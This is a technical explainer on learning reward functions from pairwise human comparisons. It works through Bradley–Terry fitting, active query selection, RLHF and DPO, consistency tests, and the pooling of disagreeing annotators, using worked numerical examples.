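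The psychologist Duncan Luce derived the same formula in 1959 from the axiom that the odds of picking A over B do not depend on what else is available. Adding a copy of route A, which could reverse AHP's ranking, therefore does not change the odds between A and B. But the economist Gérard Debreu pointed out in 1960 that the axiom has an awkward consequence. If someone is equally likely to choose A or B, adding a copy of A gives each route a third of the choices, so B's share falls even though the copy offers nothing new. This problem does not arise when every question has only two options.

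Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik (2024), in *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries*, treat the Thurstone and Bradley–Terry models as both assuming that people choose by the true difference in value plus random noise. The noise is normally distributed in Thurstone's model and logistic in Bradley and Terry's.

### Fitting weights to choices

If the score of an outcome is its reward R, the Bradley–Terry model gives the chance of choosing A over B as

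P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^-(R(A) - R(B)))

Equal rewards give 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%.

Suppose the drone's designer doesn't know the weights and calls them *a* for each minute late and *b* for each animal disturbed. The ranger answers each of two questions many times.

| Question | Choice | Log odds | Equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes late and one animal, or 10 minutes late and none? | The first, 64.6% of the time | 0.6 | 8a - b = 0.6 |
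| On time and one animal, or 6 minutes late and none? | The first, 55% of the time | 0.2 | 6a - b = 0.2 |

In the first question, disturbing one animal saves eight minutes, so the difference in reward is 8a - b. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives 2a = 0.4, so a is 0.2 and b is 1.0. These are the weights from the original example, under which one animal is worth five minutes.

With more questions than weights, no set of weights will reproduce every percentage exactly. The analyst then looks for the weights that make the observed answers most probable, by maximizing the log-likelihood

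ℓ(w) = Σ log P(chosen option over rejected option)

where the sum runs over all the answers. This is ordinary logistic regression on the differences between the options' attributes. The function has no false peaks, so a computer can simply climb until it stops rising. Extra questions also provide a test. The fitted weights imply that the ranger will accept a 10-minute delay rather than disturb three animals 73% of the time. If the true figure is 95%, something is wrong with the linear formula or with the assumption about noise.

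The two questions in the table are a poor choice because they are too similar. If the ranger answers each of them 100 times, the standard error of each percentage is about five points. If the second percentage had been 60 instead of 55, the estimated value of an animal would have dropped from 5 minutes to 1.8. At 50, it would have risen to 6. The shape of the noise matters much less here, since Thurstone's bell curve gives weights of 0.124 and 0.621, which again imply five minutes per animal.

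### Where the numbers come from

The calculation worked only because the ranger was inconsistent. Someone who never errs would pick the same flight every time, and the two questions would then establish only that 8a > b and 6a > b. The first inequality follows from the second, so all the analyst learns is that an animal is worth less than six minutes. It could be worth five minutes or five seconds. Nor do the answers say anything about the overall size of the weights, because 0.2 and 1.0 lead to the same choices as 20 and 100. (Maximizing the likelihood doesn't help, since error-free answers can leave it without a finite solution.)

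The overall size of the weights measures how reliably someone chooses. If the ranger had favoured the same flights 76.9% and 59.9% of the time, the weights would have been 0.4 and 2.0. An analyst who averaged several rangers' weights without rescaling them first would give this ranger twice the influence of the original one, only because this ranger chooses more consistently.

In *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026) fit the Bradley–Terry model when they assume answers are noisy. If they assume answers are error-free, they instead turn each answer into an inequality and use a linear program to find weights that satisfy all the inequalities. They note that these weights need not be unique.

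A questioner can also ask people directly how strongly they prefer one option to another. Bıyık (2022), in *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy*, a thesis on teaching robots through comparisons, let people place a slider between two options. Bıyık proved that if a person answers without mistakes, slider answers never leave a larger worst-case error than plain choices about the same pairs. The proof makes the strong assumption that people move the slider in proportion to the difference in reward.

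### Cutting down the possible weights

A ranger who never errs can still reveal the exchange rate if the designer changes the question after each answer. The ranger has already disturbed one animal to avoid a six-minute delay, so an animal is worth less than six minutes. The ranger accepts a three-minute delay to avoid disturbing an animal, so an animal is worth more than three. The ranger also accepts 4.5 minutes but refuses 5.25, so four answers have narrowed the value to between those two figures. Each further question can halve the interval.

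Choosing the questions is essential here. Suppose the designer had only a log of old decisions, in which every alternative to disturbing an animal was a delay of 20 minutes or more. Any value below 20 minutes would predict all of those decisions, and more decisions of the same kind would never single out five minutes. Ge and colleagues proved more generally that error-free answers to questions nobody selected are enough to predict further answers of the same kind, but that for many sets of questions no practical number of answers recovers the weights. An algorithm that picks its own questions can recover the weights efficiently, even from noisy answers.

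With more attributes, the possible weights fill a region instead of an interval. Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, describe a cutting-plane method that works as follows:

1. Scale the weights so that they sum to 1, and treat every combination as possible. For three attributes, the combinations form a triangle.
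2. Find a central point of the region. At the start, this is the point where all the weights are equal.
3. Construct two outcomes that are equally good under the central weights and that differ along the direction in which the region is widest.
4. Ask the person to choose, and discard all the weights that imply the opposite answer. The cut runs through the central point, so either answer removes a substantial part of the region.
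5. Repeat until the region is small enough.

The person can also answer "too close to call", which leaves only a thin slice around the cut.

This method is usually fast, but it can stall when the analyst wants high precision, and there is no guarantee of when it will finish. After 30 such questions, Zilberstein and colleagues switch to a second procedure that has such a guarantee. It draws a random sample from a long list of candidate outcomes and has the person sort the sample through pairwise comparisons. The resulting order rules out many candidates that the person never saw, and the procedure then draws a new sample from those that remain.

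### How many questions it takes

Zilberstein and colleagues state that any method needs at least on the order of d log(1/ε) questions, where d is the number of attributes and ε is the acceptable error in the weights. This is because the number of weight combinations that differ by more than ε grows roughly as a power of 1/ε, with the exponent set by the number of attributes, and each answer can only divide those combinations into two or three groups. Doubling the number of attributes therefore roughly doubles the number of questions needed, while halving the error adds a fixed number. For six attributes and an error of 0.05, the formula gives 6 × log₂ 20, or about 26, although the bound describes how the number of questions grows and not its exact value.

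In simulations with six attributes, 250 random questions were not enough to reach the target precision. The cutting-plane method needed up to about 50, and the combined method needed fewer. People answering questions about heart transplants needed about 40 on average, close to the simulated figure.

These numbers depend on the reward being linear. Zilberstein and colleagues show that if we assume only that more of each good attribute is never worse, the information needed to find the best compromise between just two people can grow exponentially with the number of attributes.

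### Questions for people who make mistakes

Cutting is risky when answers are noisy, because one wrong answer can permanently remove the true weights. The original ranger, who chose the better flight only 55% of the time when the alternative was a six-minute delay, would get all four narrowing questions right just 9% of the time. *Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting* (2025) found earlier methods of this kind highly vulnerable to false answers. To reduce this risk, Zilberstein and colleagues leave a margin around each cut. Bertsimas and O'Hair proposed another remedy in 2013, described in *Coordinate-wise Polyhedral Method for Eliciting Multivariate Linear Utility and Univariate Nonlinear Utility* (2026), which allows a limited number of past answers to be wrong.

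Robotics researchers more often use a choice to adjust the probabilities of possible weights than to rule some of them out. Suppose the designer thinks disturbing one animal is as bad as arriving 2, 5 or 10 minutes late, with each value equally likely, and knows that each minute of lateness lowers the reward by 0.2. The ranger then chooses to arrive on time and disturb one animal rather than arrive six minutes late.

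| Value of one animal | Probability before | Chance of this answer | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 33% | 69% | 45% |
| 5 minutes | 33% | 55% | 35% |
| 10 minutes | 33% | 31% | 20% |

A hard cut would have eliminated the last row. Here it only becomes less likely, and later answers can restore it.

Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017), in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, used this approach to learn how people want a car to drive. Their algorithm multiplies each candidate's probability by the chance of the answer under that candidate, as in the table. They call the resulting drop in the total the volume removed. The algorithm then generates the pair of trajectories that should remove the most volume. In a driving simulation, it learned the reward faster than methods that didn't select their questions. Looking only one question ahead is a reasonable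 shortcut, since finding the best whole sequence is computationally intractable. According to *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (2018), this shortcut removes at least a share 1 - ε of the volume that the best strategy would, if it gets ln(1/ε) times as many questions. Three times as many questions are therefore enough to remove 95% of that volume.

Bıyık proved that showing someone two identical trajectories maximizes the volume removed, so volume removed is the wrong measure for choosing questions. Under every candidate, each answer has a 50% chance, so any answer halves every candidate's probability and removes half the volume. But rescaling the probabilities to sum to 1 returns them to their previous values. Bıyık concludes that the method works in practice only because the search usually gets stuck before it finds the true optimum. Even then, it tends to produce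 pairs that people can barely tell apart.

Bıyık instead maximizes mutual information, the amount by which an answer is expected to reduce uncertainty about the weights. This equals the algorithm's uncertainty about the answer minus the person's uncertainty when giving it. A good question is therefore one that the person can answer easily but whose answer the algorithm can't predict. A pairwise answer can provide at most 1 bit, and comparing two identical trajectories provides 0. The question in the table provides only 0.07 bits, because the ranger would be unsure under all three values. Multiplying the amounts by five, so that the ranger chooses between disturbing five animals and arriving 30 minutes late, raises this to 0.62 bits. That gain assumes the fifth animal matters as much to the ranger as the first.

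Mutual information also gives a natural stopping point, when the best remaining question would provide too little information to justify the effort of answering it. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) compared the two rules with simulated users on four tasks, and mutual information needed fewer questions to learn the weights. Letting users answer "about equal" greatly improved volume removal, but it still needed more questions than mutual information. Other rules have different aims. *APReL* (2021), a software library for this kind of learning, includes one that looks for the best behaviour and estimates the weights only as precisely as that requires.

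People can find the process tedious even when it works. Bıyık had 15 participants train a robot arm to reach a goal without hitting an obstacle, once with five demonstrations and once with a single demonstration and 15 comparisons chosen by volume removal. They preferred the robot trained with comparisons, but several complained about waiting about 45 seconds for each new question, and one struggled to understand the questions from the clips. The study is evidence for comparisons over demonstrations, but it doesn't show how much the choice of questions contributed, because no one answered randomly chosen questions.

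### From named attributes to neural networks

All of these methods need a list of attributes, but for a task such as a backflip, nobody knows what the list should contain. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) replaced the weighted sum with a neural network that takes an observation and an action and outputs a reward. The network learns what to respond to, but the analyst no longer has weights that anyone can read.

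Contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second clips and chose the better one, usually within three to five seconds. They could also call the clips equal, which counted as half a choice for each, or impossible to compare, in which case the researchers dropped the pair. The researchers added up the network's rewards over each clip and put the totals into the Bradley–Terry formula. This assumes that people choose by summed reward, which later experiments tested. They then adjusted the network to make the contractors' choices as probable as possible. Meanwhile, the agent trained on the current version of the reward and produced new clips to compare.

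The plain formula handles careless mistakes badly. If one clip is better by 10 points of reward, a wrong answer has a probability of only 1 in 22,000 under the formula, so one misclick can distort the fit. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, which makes the error rate 5% for even the most obvious pair. This adjustment matters mostly for easy questions. With the same assumption, the weights calculated from the ranger's two percentages would rise to 0.225 and 1.127, and an animal would still be worth five minutes.

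To choose informative questions, they trained several networks on different samples of the answers and asked about the pairs on which the networks disagreed most. This was a crude substitute for the calculations above, and on some tasks it did worse than picking pairs at random. The method as a whole was still a large step forward. It learned most of the standard simulated robot tasks and Atari games they tried from between 15 minutes and five hours of a person's time, and it learned a backflip from about an hour.

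### Language models and direct preference optimization

Developers of language models adopted this approach for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A reward model, usually a language model, takes a request and a complete response and gives the response a single score. For InstructGPT, a 2022 predecessor of ChatGPT, OpenAI had annotators rank four to nine responses to each request. It then split each ranking into pairs, so nine responses provided 36 comparisons, and used the Bradley–Terry formula to fit the scores to the pairs.

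Training against the reward model usually includes a penalty for drifting away from the original language model. If β is the strength of the penalty, the best possible policy gives each response y the probability

π(y) = π₀(y) × e^(r(y)/β) / Z

where π₀ is the original model, r is the reward, and Z makes the probabilities for that request sum to 1. Rafailov and colleagues noticed in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) that this equation also works in reverse:

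r(y) = β log(π(y)/π₀(y)) + β log Z

Z is the same for all responses to a request, so it cancels in the Bradley–Terry formula, which depends only on the difference between two rewards. Developers can therefore fit the language model directly to people's choices, without training a separate reward model or running reinforcement learning. The reward of a response becomes β times the log of the factor by which training has changed its probability.

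With β at 0.1, a common setting, doubling the probability of the preferred response and halving that of the other raises the predicted chance that people will choose the preferred one to just 53%. To reach 90%, training must multiply the ratio between the two probabilities by about 3.5 billion. Small changes can add up to a factor this large because the probability of a long response is the product of hundreds of token probabilities. Still, the noise in people's choices determines how far the model moves, just as it determined the size of the ranger's weights. The method also doesn't produce a list of attributes, so a developer who wants to know how the model trades accuracy against friendliness has to infer it from the model's behaviour.

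### Comparing imagined trajectories

Researchers have recently returned to named attributes for tasks where trying out policies is dangerous or expensive. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues ask about trajectories that never took place, each described only by a list of attribute totals, such as the number of critical cases and the severity of lockdown during a pandemic. The drone questions are also of this kind, because the ranger never saw a flight.

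Two language models play a stakeholder and a facilitator discussing the task, and together they list the attributes and guess a plausible range for each. An algorithm then draws random totals from these ranges and selects the pair of trajectories about which the current estimates of the weights disagree most. The two trajectories differ in at most two attributes, which should make them easier to compare. The answers determine the weights, and the agent's environment is not used until training begins.

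Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested this on simulations of pandemic policy, insulin dosing and motorway traffic, with two known reward functions for each. They scored each learned reward from -1 to 1 by how closely its ranking of trajectories matched the known reward's ranking. In one condition, a language model answered the comparisons from a written description of the goals. For one of the insulin rewards, the resulting weights scored 0.85, while a reward function that a language model wrote directly from the same description scored 0.27. For one of the traffic rewards, the directly written function also scored 0.27, but the weights learned from comparisons scored close to zero.

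The answers to these comparisons all came from either a language model or the known reward function, not from people. The reward function can score any combination of totals, but a public health official might struggle to judge a pandemic with no lockdown and hardly any infections. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues leave open whether people can judge such cases sensibly.

### Comparing groups

A single pair of clips may also mislead by chance, because a careful robot may bump into a chair when a careless one doesn't. In *Promptable Behaviors*, Hwang, Weihs and colleagues (2023) therefore had people compare small groups of trajectories, where every trajectory in a group came from the same reward weights. The robot's task was to find objects in a simulated house, with five objectives, including speed, exploration and safety. Hwang and colleagues compared the estimated weights with weights that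 experts had chosen, using cosine similarity, which is 1 when both sets of weights have the same proportions.

| Type of comparison | Answers | Trajectories shown | Similarity to experts' weights | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single trajectories | 50 | 100 | 0.358 | 0.552 |
| Groups of two | 25 | 100 | 0.935 | 0.650 |
| Groups of five | 10 | 100 | 0.862 | 0.588 |

The win rate is the share of cases in which other participants thought the robot's behaviour fitted the intended scenario better than behaviour meant for a different scenario, so guessing would give 0.5. With the same number of trajectories, groups of two did best on both measures, but the improvement people could see was far smaller than the improvement in similarity.

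The pairwise result is also suspiciously poor. Giving all five objectives equal weight, without asking any questions, would achieve a similarity of at least 0.447 to any set of positive weights. The fitting method may explain the poor result. Hwang and colleagues required the weights to sum to 1, which prevents their overall size from adjusting to how noisy the answers are. When differences in reward are small, the likelihood under this constraint is highest with nearly all the weight on one objective, and the pairwise estimates were extremely concentrated. With 500 pairs, the similarity rose to 0.897. Groups probably do help, but a better way of fitting the weights might have made pairs look much more efficient.

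Shi, Zhu and colleagues, in *Interactive Reward Tuning*, go further and let users choose what to look at. They object that pairwise questions make people watch uninteresting clips, don't show them the wider range of possibilities, and waste their expertise. Their interface displays many behaviours as points on a map, with similar ones close together. A user selects a cluster, watches samples from it, filters out failures such as falling over, and moves to a more promising area. The method requires an agent that has already learned to act on any set of weights.

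In simulations using two models of user behavior, the interface reached average utilities of 0.95 and 0.97 after 15 queries, which was 2.6% and 7.5% better than pairwise comparison. The approach assumes that users can estimate the value of a whole cluster reasonably well. Before giving up pairwise questions, a designer would mainly need to know whether real people can do this.

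## What comparisons can and cannot reveal: mathematical results

The Bradley–Terry model gives each item a single score. A fitting program will return scores for almost any set of answers, even when no scores can explain them. Mathematical results establish when suitable scores exist, what the program returns when they don't, and what can't be learned from any number of answers.

### The cycle test

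If the model is right, the log odds of choosing A over B equal A's score minus B's. The log odds around a loop, such as A over B, B over C, and C over A, therefore sum to zero, because each score is added once and subtracted once. Conversely, if the sum is zero around every loop, suitable scores exist. If one item's score is set to 0, any other item's score is the sum of the log odds along a chain of comparisons from that item to the first. All chains give the same result, because two that disagreed would form a loop with a non-zero sum. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) proves both directions and uses the result to test whether any reward function can represent a set of choices.

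Suppose the ranger picks route A over route B 60% of the time, B over C 65% of the time, and A over C 60% of the time. The log odds are about 0.4, 0.6 and 0.4, so the sum around the loop is 0.4 + 0.6 - 0.4 = 0.6 instead of 0, and no scores fit. The first two figures imply that the ranger would pick A over C 74% of the time. These answers contain no cycle, since the ranger usually prefers A to B, B to C, and A to C, so the test can also fail when the order is clear but the strengths of preference don't add up.

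AHP's condition for perfect consistency is the same one before taking logarithms, so ratios must multiply correctly instead of log odds adding up. *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory* (Jiang, Lim and colleagues, 2008) compares it to the condition in currency markets, where traders can profit by exchanging money around a loop unless the rates multiply to 1.

The test works only when the compared pairs form a loop. If the ranger never compares A with C, some set of scores will fit the other two answers perfectly, whatever those answers are. *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data* (Singh and Davidov, 2026) proves that its statistical tests cannot detect cyclic preferences when the compared pairs form a tree, a network without loops. This seriously limits their use on preference data for language models. HH-RLHF, a public dataset of judgments on chatbot responses,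 has only two responses per conversation, too few to form a loop. OpenAI split each annotator's rankings into pairs for InstructGPT, which creates loops, but pairs taken from a single ranking can't form a cycle.

### Counting circular triads

Estimating log odds takes many answers to each question. If one person compares every pair only once, we can still count cycles. In *On the method of paired comparisons*, Kendall and Babington Smith (1940) introduced a measure based on circular triads, which are sets of three items in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A.

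The count requires only each item's number of wins. In a triad without a cycle, exactly one item beats both of the others. An item with s wins does this in s(s - 1)/2 triads, one for each pair of items it beats. Subtracting these from the total number of triads among n items gives the number of circular ones:

T = n(n - 1)(n - 2)/6 - Σ sᵢ(sᵢ - 1)/2

The coefficient of consistency is 1 - T/Tmax, where T is the number of circular triads and Tmax is the largest number possible, which is (n³ - n)/24 for odd n and (n³ - 4n)/24 for even n. Suppose the ranger compares five routes, which win 4, 2, 2, 1 and 1 comparisons. Of the ten triads, 6 + 1 + 1 = 8 have no cycle. The other two are circular, out of a possible five, so the coefficient is 0.6.

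That is less impressive than it sounds, because the coefficient for five routes would average 0.5 even if the ranger flipped a coin for every answer. Each triad would then have a one in four chance of being circular. For 50 routes, the average would be about 0.06, so a coefficient means little without the number of items. The formula also assumes that there are no ties. Kułakowski (2017), in *Inconsistency in the ordinal pairwise comparisons method with and without ties*, shows that with ties all four triads among four items can be inconsistent. The formula assumes a maximum of two, so it would give a coefficient of -1.

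A good score, as with AHP's consistency ratio, does not rule out bad answers. *Can LLMs Rank?* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a judge who draws a random ranking and answers every question according to it. The coefficient is 1, the maximum, but a second session would produce an unrelated ranking. In the paper's experiments, three language models decided which homeless households or emergency patients should have priority. Llama had the fewest circular triads, but Qwen's rankings changed least from one run to the next. Neither measure would detect a bias that a judge applied consistently in every run.

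### Splitting answers into a rankable part and a cyclic part

Jiang and colleagues developed a method that uses the strengths of preferences as well as their directions. It finds the scores whose differences best fit the data by least squares, and treats the remainder as cyclic. When three routes are compared equally often, the remainder is the loop's sum divided evenly among its three comparisons. The ranger's loop sums to 0.6, so the cyclic part of each comparison is 0.2.

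| Comparison | Observed log odds | Rankable part | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| B over C | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| A over C | 0.4 | 0.6 | -0.2 |

The rankable part passes the cycle test and gives scores of 0.6, 0.4 and 0. The squares of the two parts add up to the squares of the data (0.56 + 0.12 = 0.68), so the cyclic part accounts for 18% of the total. Jiang and colleagues call the size of the cyclic part a "certificate of reliability" for the ranking. Sampling error alone will produce some cyclic part, so an analyst needs to check whether it is larger than expected by chance. Singh and Davidov propose tests for this, which detected cyclic structure much more often in their simulations than Kendall and Babington Smith's count did.

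The location of the cyclic part also affects which parts of a ranking are reliable. Jiang and colleagues imagine food lovers who disagree in circles about hamburgers, hot dogs and pizza, and again about caviar, foie gras and truffles, but who nearly all prefer the second group to the first. Their ranking is reliable between the two groups but not within either. Checking triangles for cycles is enough only if people have compared every pair, because when some pairs are missing, a longer loop may not add up even though every triangle does.

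A cyclic part can come from a clear rule rather than a mistake. Suppose the ranger always picks the route that does better on at least two of three attributes. From best to worst, the routes rank A, B, C for punctuality, B, C, A for wildlife, and C, A, B for noise. The ranger will choose A over B, B over C, and C over A every time. No linear reward could describe this rule, because the rule ignores how much better one route is than another on each attribute.

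### Hard because close, or hard because hidden

If people choose each of two options half the time, the Bradley–Terry model assigns them equal value. But Xing points out that people may have missed a difference between the options. For example, a chatbot's answer can be fluent and contain a dangerous error that takes ten minutes to find. Xing calls a comparison "hard because close" if the options have similar value, and "hard because hidden" if the difference is large but difficult to notice.

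To separate the two, Xing writes the log odds for each question as

log odds = η + β × (difference in value)

Value here means what the person would conclude after considering all the relevant information. β measures attention and is 0 if the person takes in nothing about the difference. η represents habit, such as a tendency to choose the first option or the longer answer. The formula is motivated by rational inattention, an economic theory in which people weigh the benefit of information against the effort of getting it. It doesn't fully follow from that theory, so it is best read as a plausible description.

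Attention that is the same for every question does no harm, because it only multiplies all the scores by a constant. If attention varies from question to question, the log odds will generally fail the cycle test. But if annotators favour concise answers, and this adds a fixed bonus to each answer's score, the log odds still sum to zero around every loop and the fitted reward includes the bonus. So although the cycle test can show that no score fits, passing it doesn't show that the fitted score measures value.

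### When every majority is right and the ranking is wrong

Xing constructs an example with three options, A, B and C, whose true values are 2, 1 and 0. People have no habits, but they notice the difference between B and C much more easily than the other differences. The log odds are ε for A over B, ε for A over C and 5ε for B over C, where ε is a small positive number. If ε is 0.1, people choose the better option 52.5%, 52.5% and 62.2% of the time, so the majority is right for every pair.

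Now fit the Bradley–Terry model, with the three questions asked equally often and C's score set to 0. The best fit makes each option's predicted number of wins equal its actual number. For small ε, this reduces to two equations for the scores of A and B:

2A - B = 2ε

2B - A = 4ε

The solution is A = 8ε/3 and B = 10ε/3, so the model ranks B first.

The fit ranks B above A because B wins 54.9% of its comparisons and A wins 52.5%. B's large margin over C more than makes up for its narrow loss to A. The split into parts gives the same answer. The loop sums to ε + 5ε - ε = 5ε, so the fit subtracts 5ε/3 from A's lead over B, which is more than the original lead of ε. Xing confirmed that the reversal also occurs at ε = 0.4, where people choose B over C 88% of the time.

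### Why more answers don't help

Xing proves that an analyst can't estimate value, attention and habit together from comparisons alone. Any values and any levels of attention will fit the data perfectly if each question's habit is set to the part of its log odds that they don't explain. For example, the percentages in the example are compatible with values of 0, 1 and 2, which make C the best option, if habit pushes people towards A and B strongly enough.

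If habit is ruled out, the values must rank each pair as the majority does, but their sizes remain undetermined. With suitable levels of attention, values of 100, 1 and 0 fit the answers as well as 2, 1 and 0. A more flexible reward model has the same problem, because each answer depends only on the sum of habit and attention-weighted value.

Inattention increases the number of answers an analyst needs, even when the respondent has no habits and the level of attention is known. To identify the better of two options with at most a 5% chance of error, the analyst needs at least four answers if attention times the difference in value is 1, and at least 325 if that product is 0.1. If attention is zero, no number of answers is enough.

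The missing information has to come from another kind of measurement, and Xing suggests response times. In an existing dataset, 25 people made 31,854 judgments about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. Each choice carried about 0.0001 bits of information about the size of the difference, while the response time carried 0.035. People took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. Response times are promising, but 0.035 bits is still very little, and judging angles is much simpler than judging a chatbot's advice.

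Xing's theory is hard to test because it can fit any set of choices, which is also why attention is hard to estimate. Xing found a small cyclic part, larger than chance would explain, in votes on the website Chatbot Arena, but notes that combining votes from different people could also have produced it.

### The answer depends on the questions

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that when no scores fit, the program still converges on the scores whose predicted choice probabilities are closest to the real ones on average. They measure closeness by Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The average weights each pair by how often it appears in the data, so the resulting scores depend on which questions the analyst selected.

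Xing's example shows how much this can matter. In the table, people's answers stay the same and only how often the analyst asks each question changes. The scores are multiples of ε, for small ε.

| Share of questions (A–B : B–C : A–C) | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 : 1 : 1 | 2.67 | 3.33 | 0 |
| 2 : 1 : 1 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 4 : 1 : 1 | 3.22 | 2.78 | 0 |
| 0 : 1 : 1 | 1 | 5 | 0 |
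| 1 : 1 : 0 | 6 | 5 | 0 |

If the analyst asks about the other two pairs equally often, A ranks first only when the analyst asks about A and B more than twice as often as about either of those pairs. Leaving out the comparison of A with C also puts A first. The last two rows fit the answers perfectly and pass the cycle test, because there is no loop to check, but a different option ranks first in each.

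More data brings the program closer to its target scores, but it does not remove the prediction error that arises when no scores can explain the choices. Pukdee and colleagues simulated two sets of choices, one that scores could explain exactly and one that no scores could explain. They designed both so that the program should converge on the same scores. With 131,072 comparisons, the program came close to those scores in both cases, but its predicted probabilities were off by an average of 6.6 percentage points for the choices that no scores could explain, compared with 2.8 points for the others.

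They also show that the Bradley–Terry model always holds when the preferred and rejected responses to a request come from two independent sources. A response's score is then the logarithm of the ratio between how often it appears as the preferred response and how often it appears as the rejected one. Developers meet this condition if they generate good and bad responses separately, but probably not if they create the preferred response by editing the rejected one.

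Coverage also matters in practice. Pukdee and colleagues trained reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four datasets and tested them on UltraFeedback, a collection of general requests. Training on UltraFeedback gave 82% accuracy. SHP, whose comparisons covered the differences in the test set well, gave 78%, while HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, which emphasize safety, gave 74% and 75%. Another reward model supplied the test labels, so these figures measure agreement with that model rather than with people.

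### Best-of-N data

Developers often build comparisons by sampling N responses from a language model, picking the best and pairing it with one of the rest. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar worked out what such data teaches a reward model in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026). They assume a judge who never makes mistakes. In the simplest version, the rejected response is a fresh sample from the same language model, and the learned reward for a response y is

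r(y) = log(probability that y is the best of N / probability of sampling y) + constant

If there are many possible responses and none is common, the reward is approximately (N - 1) log F, where F is the share of the language model's responses that y matches or beats. This reward ranks responses correctly, but the gaps between them depend on N and on the language model. For the same two responses, the best possible one scores 0.69 more than the median one when N = 2 and 4.85 more when N = 8. The judge only picked the best response, so the data contains no information about how much better it was.

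The gap between two responses also grows with the number of sampled responses that fall between them. A developer could make a small improvement look large by generating many responses of intermediate quality.

In practice, the rejected response usually comes from the same batch as the winner. The better response in a given pair then always wins, so a perfect fit would push the two scores apart without limit. Pukdee and colleagues prove that if the reward model's scores are bounded, the result approaches the simpler formula as N grows. A larger N also makes the responses easier to tell apart but leaves fewer comparisons among mediocre ones, so they recommend a large N when labels are scarce and a smaller one when generating responses is the main expense.

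### Pooling people who disagree

So far the answers could have come from one person, but reward models usually learn from many annotators. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that if all pairs are equally common, the fitted scores rank items by their Borda count, the average share of comparisons that each item wins. The Borda count is a voting rule, so anyone who fits a single reward to pooled choices is using that rule to combine the annotators' preferences, usually without having chosen it.

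Suppose 55% of rangers rank three routes A, B, C and the other 45% rank them B, C, A. Nobody makes mistakes.

| Route | Wins against the other two | Borda count | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 55% against B, 55% against C | 55% | 0.99 |
| B | 45% against A, 100% against C | 72.5% | 1.52 |
| C | 45% against A, 0% against B | 22.5% | 0 |

A majority of rangers prefers route A to B, and A to C, but the fitted scores rank B first. They also predict that 63% of rangers would choose B over A, when only 45% do. Including route C in the data causes both errors, although every ranger prefers B to C. Without C, A would beat B by 55% to 45%.

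Putting B first could be right, since no ranger ranks it last and 45% rank A last. Whether A or B is better for the group depends on how strongly the rangers feel, which their choices don't show. B is the natural compromise if the majority finds A only slightly better and the minority strongly dislikes A, but A does more good in total if the majority strongly prefers it and the minority barely minds. The rangers would give identical answers in both cases. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average utility from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data.

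In one example, most users of a college admissions chatbot come from high-income families, and most prefer answers that don't mention Pell Grants, which are US government grants for low-income students. Training on their choices removes this information, which spares most users a minor annoyance but greatly harms the few who need it. However, the learned scores usually give the same ranking as average utility if people's departures from the average utility have the same distribution for every option and are independent between options.

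The Borda count also rewards dishonesty. If the 55% who favour A pretended to rank the routes A, C, B, B's count would fall to 45% and C's would rise to 50%, so A would win with 55%. Annotators who understood this could steer a model by misreporting their second choices.

Pooled data can at least reveal that a conflict exists. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained a model that gives each response a range of possible scores instead of one. They used HH-RLHF, where some annotators chose the more helpful response and others the less harmful one, and trained the model without labels showing which criterion each annotator had used. Ordinary training produced a reward model that preferred the harmful response for 25% of jailbreaks (prompts designed to trick a chatbot into misbehaving). Judging responses by the low end of their ranges cut this to 13%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell only from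 68% to 66%.

### Learning the preference relation itself

Some researchers conclude that we should give up the single score. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) considers it a decisive disadvantage that models like Bradley–Terry rule out cycles in advance. *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026) points out that pooling people's preferences can create cycles even when each person is consistent. If a third of rangers rank the routes A, B, C, a third B, C, A and a third C, A, B, then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds B to C, and two thirds C to A. The fitted scores would be equal for all three routes, so they would predict an even split on every question.

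*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) replaces the reward model with a preference model, which takes two responses and estimates the probability that a person prefers the first. Training becomes a game in which two policies each generate a response and the preference model picks the winner. Training aims for a Nash equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing its policy. Because the game is symmetric, an equilibrium policy wins at least half the time on average against any opponent. In the three-way cycle, it picks each route a third of the time. Voting theorists call such a solution a maximal lottery, and *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes Nash learning as the same idea applied to policies.

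When one option beats every other by a majority, the equilibrium always picks it. This corrects the result in Xing's example, where A wins both its comparisons and is the best option. The equilibrium also picks A for the rangers who split 55 to 45, with or without route C. But it would pick A even if the minority had far more at stake, because a preference model contains no more information about strength of feeling than the choices do. Xing adds that such a model learns what people choose, not what they would value after proper consideration. If habit leads most people to choose the worse option, the equilibrium policy will pick it too.

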